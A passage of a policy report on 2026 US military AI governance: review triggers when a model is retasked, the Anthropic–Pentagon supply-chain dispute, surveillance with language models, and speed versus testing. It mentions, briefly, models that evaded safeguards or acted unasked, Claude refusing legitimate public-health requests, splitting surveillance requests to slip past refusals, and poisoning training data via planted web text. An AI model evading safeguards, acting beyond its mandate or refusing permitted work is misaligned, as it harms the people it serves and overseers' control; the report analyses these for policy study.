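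### The deadlines of September and October

NSPM-11 cancelled NSM-25 and its associated guidance at once but gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a new policy for AI in national security systems. The same deadline applied to an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The test methods were due on 3 October.

By early December, there was no public sign of any of the three, though officials may have finished them without publishing them. NSPM-11 sends the test methods to two White House officials for review and allows publication only "where appropriate". There is also a precedent from April, when the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. The change became public only when Bloomberg reviewed the document, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a repost of Bloomberg's report.

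A separate White House memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), sets cybersecurity rules for national security systems, but it is not the missing AI policy.

The new AI policy could once again make the rules depend on how AI is used. Under NSPM-11, it should be as consistent as is appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies. Those rules classify AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, a test close to the one in NSM-25. Until the policy appears, outsiders can't tell whether agencies have a common rule on new uses of AI or only their own rules.

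### When a weapon changes

Directive 3000.09 is much more specific about when a review is required, but it applies only to weapons. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it qualifies for an exemption. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

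People often misdescribe the directive. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the earlier version, explains that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", and that it exempts cyber weapons.

The directive covers changes to existing weapons as well as new weapons. A previously approved weapon needs another senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Smaller changes still require testers to check that the safety features work. The testing rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that commanders and operators must have training and doctrine to help them understand what the system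 can and can't do in realistic conditions.

If a drone used a language model to interpret its orders, a new page of instructions could change its mission or targets enough to require a review. Among current US rules, this requirement comes closest to making retasking a trigger for review. It doesn't apply to the strike cell, whose tool only gives officers a list.

That could change in an afternoon if an engineer connected the list to a group of armed drones that attack whatever is at the top without waiting for an officer to choose. The drones and the tool together would then be an autonomous weapon, even though the model, its instructions and its rankings hadn't changed. The system would still meet the definition if an officer were watching and could stop it.

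According to NDTV, the revised targeting doctrine contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide any. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

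Someone must also decide whether a change is big enough to need a review. Human Rights Watch (2023) found it unclear which person or agency makes that decision. A Pentagon official would not say whether any weapon had ever gone through the senior review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as still largely unwilling to explain how it applies the directive.

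NSPM-11 requires an annual review of the directive, which may keep its definitions up to date but doesn't require anyone to retest a weapon. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in a letter of 12 June how it would limit the risks if updating the directive sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions rather than replacing them, since people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. For general-purpose models, the most useful update would cover software that becomes part of a weapon when somebody connects it to one.

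The Pentagon's recent memo on counter-drone weapons covers another kind of equipment but has clearer wording. The services can rely on an earlier safety review while the weapon, its configuration and its use stay the same. They need a new review only if a material change brings a new risk. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon release reposted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, also describes how the memo speeds up approval. Lawyers generally have 10 days once they have the necessary information. Officials must give reasons for any refusal, and if they don't act within 30 days, the applicant tells the secretary's office. Officials can give interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable.

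The Pentagon has since reissued the memo (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so some details may have changed. The memo does not cover language models. If its wording applied to the strike cell, the old review would not carry over, because the configuration and use case both differ. A second strike cell with the same model, instructions and connections might reasonably rely on the first one's review if its reports were similar.

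The September software instruction doesn't fill the gap. It requires human approval when AI-generated code changes a function critical to safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. But an officer can type new instructions for a model without changing any code.

### Is a targeting tool a weapon?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires states to review new weapons. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare", it must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires lawyers to review weapons before the department acquires them.

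Under a 2006 guide by the International Committee of the Red Cross, the review also covers existing weapons that have been modified in ways that alter their function. According to the committee's commentary on the protocol, the state bases its assessment on the normal use it expects for the weapon at the time. A review of one expected use is therefore little help in assessing another.

Whether any of this applies to the strike cell depends on whether its ranking tool counts as a weapon. The case for excluding it is that weapons cause injury or damage, and a ranked list doesn't. Officers also use maps, photographs and spreadsheets to plan attacks, and no state conducts a weapons review every time its forces adopt a new spreadsheet. If every source of advice counted as a weapon, lawyers would have too much to review and might give real weapons less attention.

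The case for including a decision-support model in Article 36 reviews rests on the words "means or method", which cover how a force fights as well as the weapons it uses. If a command used to examine 50 targets a day and now approves 1,000 with a model's help, the model has changed how the command selects attacks. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that these reviews should extend to some AI decision-support systems. Her view is more persuasive where officers have only seconds to check a recommendation, because the model's output then largely determines what they attack.

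A sensible dividing line would be how much the decision depends on the tool. A search engine that finds reports for an officer to read is close to a map, while a ranking that officers follow in 95 cases out of 100 without opening the reports is closer to a method of attack. But the legal category would then depend on how officers behave, which can change with workload even if the software doesn't. A state would have to monitor how often officers reject the tool's suggestions to know when the review was due.

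Even if the tool were excluded from Article 36, commanders would still have to take feasible precautions before each attack, including checking that the target is a military objective. A lawyer can ask at that point how the target got onto the list. This check happens before every attack, so it still applies when the tool's instructions change, even if nobody reports the change. But it comes late, and a lawyer examining one target can't see that the tool has left the most important target off the list, or that it goes wrong one time in 50.

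### What Congress has ordered

Statutory rules have mattered more since January because the Barrier Removal Board can't waive them. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 contains three relevant measures, including the testing sandbox. Kane and Chaudhry reported that the Pentagon had missed the sandbox deadline as of August.

The second is a team to assess AI models across the department. The act required the Pentagon to set it up by June 2026, produce a common assessment framework a year later and assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The third is the AI Futures Steering Committee, which is meant to plan how the department will handle more advanced AI. There is no public evidence that either the team or the committee has started work, though both could be operating without publicity.

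Unlike a use-based rule, assessment by a set date does not depend on anyone admitting to a new use. It would also catch systems that drifted into new missions years ago. But if the strike cell retasked its model the day after an assessment, it could use the model for the new mission without review until the next one. If a model changes every 60 days, an annual assessment would examine about one version in six.

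The defense act for fiscal year 2027 could put parts of Directive 3000.09 outside the board's control. The Senate's bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require incident reports, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. A Senate committee has approved the package (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The public record does not show that these provisions have become law.

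The same bill could change who does the testing. Section 917 would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational tests, according to the National Law Review, which noted in October that only the Senate's version of the bill contained the section. The Pentagon plans to have a similar Autonomous Warfare Command operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to a memo quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A command that tests its own weapons could respond quickly to a change of mission, but it would also be judging weapons it wants to use. Congress created the independent test office to avoid that conflict of interest.

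A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, focuses on suppliers. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to disclose their security measures, who has access to their model weights, and past cases in which models evaded safeguards or acted without being asked (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

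The companies would confirm at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours. They would report serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding them to be material. The senators proposed the bill in October, and there is no sign yet that it has passed.

These reports would warn testers early about faults in a model they already use, but would not reveal a change of mission, because a supplier often can't see what a classified unit does with its model. The threshold may also exclude a small company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for a single military command.

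### Rules in Europe and China

Under the European Union's AI Act, an organisation that gives an AI system a new purpose can become legally responsible as its provider if the new purpose is high-risk, even if the model's weights don't change. For example, a company might take a chatbot that drafts letters and instruct it to rank job applicants, a use that the Act lists as high-risk. This kind of rule would cover the strike cell, but the Act excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

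The EU AI Act's military exclusion also depends on how a model is used. If an army's model starts helping the police, even temporarily, the Act can apply to it. But moving a model from maintenance to targeting within the same army has no effect under the Act.

A different test applies to the general-purpose model itself. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the further training uses more than a third of the original training compute. The compute for ordinary training is roughly

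C = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

If the number of weights stays the same, the threshold is a third of the tokens used in the original training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so its threshold would be about 5 trillion. The rank-8 adapter discussed earlier could hold around 48 million tokens of examples, about a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Even training on those examples ten times would stay far below it.

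The threshold works reasonably well for determining who must document a model, since it spares thousands of small developers from duties meant for large ones. But it would be a poor trigger for retesting a model when its mission changes, because training only 13 parameters sharply raised one model's mathematics score, and giving a model new instructions takes no training compute.

Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I and conducts Article 36 reviews. In November 2024 its defence ministry also published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that covers a system's whole life and gives each defence organisation a senior officer responsible for AI. That officer could be a sensible person to tell about a new use, but a unit would still have to recognise that the use was new.

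NATO's principles for responsible AI, adopted in 2021, call for explicit, well-defined use cases and testing within them. By that standard, the strike cell's tool needs new test evidence for its new use. But the principles are not legally binding, and each ally applies them through its own procedures. Two allies may therefore share a target list when one has tested the model for ranking targets and the other has tested it only for summarising reports.

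China is also a party to the protocol. In United Nations talks in 2018, it said that one mark of an unacceptable autonomous weapon is the ability to learn and expand its functions beyond human expectations. This describes a system that changes itself, not one that an officer has given new instructions. China's 2023 rules on generative AI govern services offered to the public, and its armed forces have not published rules on retasking a model.

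### Which trigger would catch the strike cell?

| Rule | What sets off a review or other duty | Would new instructions alone do so? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 strategy | A model's public release starts the 30-day target for fielding | No |
| NSPM-11 | A supplier's material modification needs government approval | No |
| NSM-25, cancelled in June 2026 | A high-impact or restricted use | Probably |
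| Directive 3000.09 | A new autonomous weapon, or a substantial change to an approved one | Not while officers select the targets |
| Counter-drone memo | A material change that creates a new risk | Yes, but it doesn't cover language models |
| Article 36 | A new weapon, means or method of warfare | Disputed |
| EU AI Act, new purpose | A purpose that makes a system high-risk | Yes, but not for purely military use |
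| EU guidelines on models | Further training above a third of the original compute | No |
| 2026 defence act | A set date for assessing major systems | No |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill | A 90-day certification or an incident at the supplier | No |

Only rules triggered by a new use would cover the strike cell, and none of those in the table currently binds it in the United States. One reason may be that such rules are hard to administer. GenAI.mil has about 100,000 custom agents, and each could count as a new use. Spending an hour reviewing each one would take a specialist 100,000 hours, or more than 62 years at 1,600 hours a year, mostly on agents that do routine work such as formatting slides.

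A short form could identify which agents need review. Anyone who created or changed an agent would state who will use its output, whether it can act in other software, and whether it could influence an attack, an arrest or someone's safety. Software would approve most agents immediately. If 1% needed an hour with a specialist, the reviews would take 1,000 hours, less than one person's working year.

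The people filling in the form would have a reason to play down the risk, because an honest answer could delay their tool. The software could check some answers itself, for example by flagging any agent connected to a store of targeting reports. The strike cell would then trigger a review by making that connection, even if its officers still saw the tool as a way to summarise documents.

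## Who can stop a model being put to a new mission?

A review form works only if the unit's own organisation enforces it. If the strike cell's commanders like their ranking tool and see no need for a review, somebody outside the unit would have to object. That could be the company that made the model, the company that runs the servers, a judge or Congress. All have some power over the model, but most can't see how the strike cell uses it.

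### What each party can see and stop

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's legal dispute with the Pentagon. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Claude ran on the Pentagon's systems. Much of the description comes from Anthropic's witnesses, but the government did not rebut it.

A supplier's usage terms are promises by the customer. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms. It could not read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter a model or shut it down after delivery. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, recorded a risk score for each prompt, but the software couldn't block anything.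 Anthropic couldn't see the scores either, so it would learn of a breach only if somebody told it.

The strike cell's tool wouldn't have broken these terms, because officers still choose the targets. The terms prohibited two uses and allowed most other new missions.

Refusals trained into a model work on any network, because they are part of its weights. But the model reacts only to the text it receives. An officer who asks it to sort a list of sites by importance may not mention an attack. Someone could split a surveillance project into small requests, such as extracting names and matching addresses, none of which looks objectionable on its own. Further training can also weaken refusals.

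Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Because the agency reported the problem, Anthropic was able to work with the government and other companies to fix it.

Whoever runs the servers can, in principle, cut off access. On a classified network, the operator may be a contractor or the government, and NSPM-11 bars suppliers from disabling systems that agencies depend on. A supplier that objects to a mission can still withhold the next version, but the old one will keep running.

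| Who | What they can see on a classified network | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier, through its terms | Only what the customer or a whistleblower reveals | Future sales and new versions |
| Supplier, through training | Nothing, though the model reacts to each prompt | Requests that the model recognises as forbidden |
| Company running the servers | Depends on the contract and its staff's clearances | Access, unless the contract or the government forbids it |
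| Pentagon | Prompts, documents and logs, if somebody keeps and reads them | Any use, within minutes |
| Courts | What the parties put before them | Unlawful actions, once somebody with the right to sue does so |
| Congress | What agencies report, including in secret briefings | Any use within its constitutional powers, by law or by refusing money, but slowly |

The Pentagon is by far the best placed to see what a mission involves and to stop it quickly, but it is also the organisation that wants the mission done.

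### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

Anthropic's limits didn't worry the Pentagon at first. The Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it a contract in July 2025.

The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. In January 2026 the Pentagon's AI strategy required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

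Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

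Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. This second threat implied that the military needed a model whose maker he was also threatening to label a risk.

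Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. He formally applied the label under two laws on 3 March.

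Michael supplied a four-page memo, dated 2 March, to justify the designation. It warned that a "hostile" company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and got opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law at issue in that case, Section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit that definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond.

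The government weakened its case by changing its account of the danger. In mid-March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might well shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. A week later he mentioned only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. They also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left the claim that the Pentagon couldn't trust the company.

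The other designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend it while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in an active war.

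On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1. The Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add harmful functions to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as having no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the Act required malicious intent.

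| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252: risk from "an adversary" | Supply Chain Security Act: risk from "any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Procedural steps the Pentagon skipped | Harmful to Anthropic | Harmless |
| Result | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation stands |

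The courts also read the same events differently. Steptoe reports that the D.C. Circuit relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at a public health agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. Lin noted that the agency had been using the commercial version and that Anthropic had fixed the problem. The Pentagon's evidence about an operation was a remark to a software vendor in which an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use. Michael identified no attempt to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

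*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, and the ruling did not rely on it. Every major commercial model refuses some requests, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the Act could now reach other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

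On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026), though three cases are a weak basis for a forecast.

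There was no public sign of a decision by early December. Until there is one, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while the California injunction protects Anthropic from the wider ban.

The courts in both cases were deciding how far the government can go in punishing a company that refuses its demands. Neither case could have given Anthropic control over the Pentagon's missions. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

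### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to the extracts OpenAI published, the agreement allows use for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording in early March against intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. It also said that its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and with cleared staff involved.

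The two companies' written terms differ less than the dispute suggests. OpenAI's limit on weapons mostly follows the Pentagon's own rules, whereas Anthropic's would have applied even to lawful weapons. The wording on purchased data may be stricter than the law, because agencies can often buy such data legally. OpenAI's cloud arrangement might let it notice misuse that Anthropic could not have seen. But outsiders can't judge how well any of this works without the full contract and some account of what OpenAI's staff can see.

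In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater". He was writing about a direct competitor on the day his own company lost the Pentagon's business, so his opinion isn't independent.

Less is public about other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The January strategy requires the "any lawful use" clause, so the eight companies that reached agreements in May presumably accepted some version of it, perhaps with side conditions like OpenAI's.

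### Should the maker or the government decide?

The case for letting the government decide rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but the public can't vote out a company's chief executive. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. If every supplier added its own limits, a commander would also need to know which model each tool used before giving an order.

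Emergencies make the problem worse. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A crew facing an incoming missile couldn't wait for that call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

But a company that declines to sell for a particular use isn't commanding anyone, and the government can buy elsewhere. That argument is stronger now that the Pentagon has several language models than it was in February, when Claude was the only one on the military's classified systems.

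Anthropic's case begins with its knowledge of its own models. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from understanding "how these particular models behave", not from second-guessing military operations. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before using it, and they know far more than Anthropic about the missions. But the Pentagon also relies heavily on suppliers' own tests, so it has some reason to listen when a supplier says that its model isn't ready.

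This argument supports the limit on weapons better than the one on surveillance. Better models and good test results could eventually show that an autonomous weapon is reliable enough, and the reason for the limit would disappear. With surveillance, a more capable model increases the danger that Anthropic described. Anthropic's case for that limit depends on whether the law has fallen behind.

Both sides accept that the models are unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Anthropic had given a similar reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. The government concluded it needed a supplier without such limits, but another supplier's model may be just as unpredictable.

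One compromise would keep the final decision with the government. Suppliers could state which uses they have tested and where their models tend to fail, and the Pentagon would have to test any other use itself before relying on it. This testing requirement would have applied to the strike cell's tool, which neither of Anthropic's two limits covered.

### Turning a foreign intelligence tool on Americans

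Suppose an intelligence agency connects a language model to a database of intercepted foreign messages. An analyst asks it to list everyone who has discussed a shipment with a certain arms dealer abroad and to summarise their politics. The analyst then makes the same request about the people in a town in Ohio. The model, its instructions and the database are unchanged, so a rule triggered by a new system or a modification wouldn't apply.

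Agencies were already searching foreign intelligence for Americans, but language models remove a practical limit on how much of it can be read. If a database held 10 million messages of 200 words each, a person reading 200 words a minute would need about 167,000 hours to read them, or 104 years at 1,600 hours a year. For a model, the same messages would be roughly 2.7 billion tokens, which would cost about $2,700 to read at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

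Legal limits on surveillance of Americans still apply under "any lawful use". The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires a court order before an agency can target an American's communications. Executive Order 12333 governs much of the intelligence gathering that the Act doesn't cover, and the Pentagon's procedures under that order restrict how its agencies collect, keep, search and share information about Americans. These rules apply whether a person or a model does the searching. In February, the Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it described as illegal.

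Critics argue that much intrusive surveillance is legal. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, agencies can collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. The database also holds messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and analysts can search it for an American by name.

EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the digital rights group filed in the Anthropic case, cites an April 2022 surveillance court opinion describing an FBI search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had a strong enough link to foreign influence to meet the legal standard. The FBI ran an ordinary search of data it already held, without a language model.

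Congress tightened the FBI's rules in 2024, but a proposal to require a warrant for most such searches failed in the House of Representatives in a 212–212 tie. Opponents said these searches help identify Americans whom foreign spies or hackers are targeting, and that a warrant could come too late.

Agencies can also buy data. The police generally need a warrant to get someone's location history from a phone company, but data brokers sell similar records taken from phone apps. The House passed a bill in April 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it. A model could combine purchased locations with public posts and property records to describe one person's life, although each source reveals little on its own.

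The rules also focus more on what agencies collect and search for than on what they infer. NSM-25 had banned some inferences from biometric data, but it is no longer in force. Software that flags searches containing an American's name or phone number might miss a plain-language question about "the man who organises the dockworkers' protests".

Courts have trouble reviewing these practices because people rarely know that an agency has searched for them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 from lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. Unless somebody leaks a search or prosecutors use the results in a trial, the main checks are the agency's own logs, its inspector general, the surveillance court and the congressional intelligence committees. Somebody has to read the logs, and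 models can produce them much faster than people can.

### Where a supplier's control ends

A supplier of a closed model can at least stop selling it. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the company has no practical way to get them back. A licence may forbid certain uses, but it restrains only people who respect it or whom the company can sue.

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, published a paper on ChatBIT, a tool for military questions and intelligence work. Reuters reported that November that they had fine-tuned an early version of Meta's Llama model with 13 billion weights. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called the work unauthorised, but it could do little more than object.

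ChatBIT was a modest project that used about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a sixteenth as many as EdgeRunner later used. There was no public evidence that Chinese forces relied on it. Days after the report, Meta changed its policy to let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. The earlier terms had kept out American customers who obeyed them but had not stopped the Chinese researchers from using the model.

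China no longer needs American models for this kind of work. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence with no limits on use. In October 2025, Reuters reported that it had seen a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's model family. It also described a military vehicle that its maker, the state arms company Norinco, said used DeepSeek. Researchers at a university in Xi'an claimed that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same.

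These records are better evidence of interest than of capability. A tender lists what a buyer wants, which may differ from what the buyer receives, and Reuters could not establish whether suppliers had built all the products. Bidders have a reason to name a fashionable model, and the most sensitive purchases are probably secret. The Xi'an researchers' claim is about speed and, like the figures for US tools, doesn't show how good the assessments were.

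Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were also only about four months behind the best closed ones. If a supplier refused a mission, a customer could therefore switch to an open model about as good as the closed models of four months earlier. For a command that gets a new version every 60 days, that would mean going back about two versions. The estimate covers general capability, though, and an open model could be further behind on a particular military task.

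This applies to the Pentagon as well as its rivals. If the strike cell had adapted an open-weight model on its own server, no supplier could have read its prompts, enforced usage terms or withheld the existing model. Only people inside the Pentagon would have been in a position to notice the new mission.

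## Is it worth fielding a model before it has been fully checked?

Suppose someone in the Pentagon does notice the strike cell's new tool. Even a fast evaluation takes several weeks, and the commander has to decide whether officers may use the tool in the meantime. Published answers to the general question range from fielding models before they are fully checked to keeping commercial models out of military systems altogether.

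### Speed, testing or separation

In the Department of War's January strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth calls military AI a race and tells staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". His main argument is that if troops get a tool early, they can report its faults within days, and developers can send out a better version before the enemy has adapted to the last one. He wants the department's priority AI projects to use failure to improve faster, and he wants officials to weigh risks as they would in a war.

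The strategy doesn't estimate either risk or define "imperfect alignment". Researchers usually take "alignment" to mean how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. A model that follows every instruction but mistakes a school for a barracks isn't misaligned in that sense, so it is unclear whether Hegseth's sentence covers such errors. Learning from failure also requires somebody to notice it, and the strike cell may never find out that it attacked the wrong building.

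Kane and Chaudhry accept most of the case for speed and think the removal of barriers was long overdue. But they think the advantage goes to the military that uses AI most widely, which may not be the first to field the most advanced system. In their view, testing helps AI spread because operators refuse tools they don't trust. They propose a new priority project, under a single leader, that would cover evaluation, staff, computing and data. If it hadn't moved enough money to those needs within two years, Hegseth would ask Congress for dedicated funding.

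The record only partly supports Kane and Chaudhry's claim about trust. Central Command relied on Claude in Iran without any published evaluation of how well it ranked targets, so people under pressure do adopt tools with little evidence that they work. Kane and Chaudhry themselves worry that people will defer too much to fluent recommendations. An officer who trusts a tool too much needs the protection that testing provides, but won't demand testing before using the tool.

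Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that the military may need to keep its systems separate from commercial models. Commercial models give an enemy more ways to attack, such as planting text on public web pages that developers later collect for training, or exploiting the people who grade a model's answers. Nobody can trace all the data and labour behind a commercial model, although traceability is a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems.

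Another worry is that targeting capability could spread. Commercial models are trained on personal information, which is useful for finding and following people. Because these models are widely available, an adversary could use them against the citizens whose data they were trained on.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies of using the terms of safety engineering while abandoning its thresholds. Safety engineers have to show that a system's risk in a specific use falls within a limit society has already accepted. The paper cites Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought experts should measure risks and democratic institutions should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the risks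 of everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that he wanted limits even during the Cold War arms race.

One scale, called safety integrity levels, rates systems by how often they fail when needed, from up to 10% of the time to less than 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that a tool meets the strictest level, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. A specialist who spent 20 minutes marking each trial would need more than six years to finish.

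Human analysts might not meet the scale's loosest level. In the Army's 2024 comparison, they identified 84% of objects correctly, an error rate of 16%. That rate is only roughly comparable to the scale, which measures failures of a safety function, because a colleague may catch a wrong identification before it does any harm. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a yardstick because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to call a tool safe just because it matches an analyst. But a commander who turns the tool down still has to rely on the analysts, so their error rate matters to the decision.

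Khlaaf and colleagues concede that even a separate model built only for the military would make errors and could reveal its training data through its answers. It would also have to be trained from scratch, unlike EdgeRunner's military model, which began as an OpenAI model whose training data the military can't trace.

### Putting numbers on the choice

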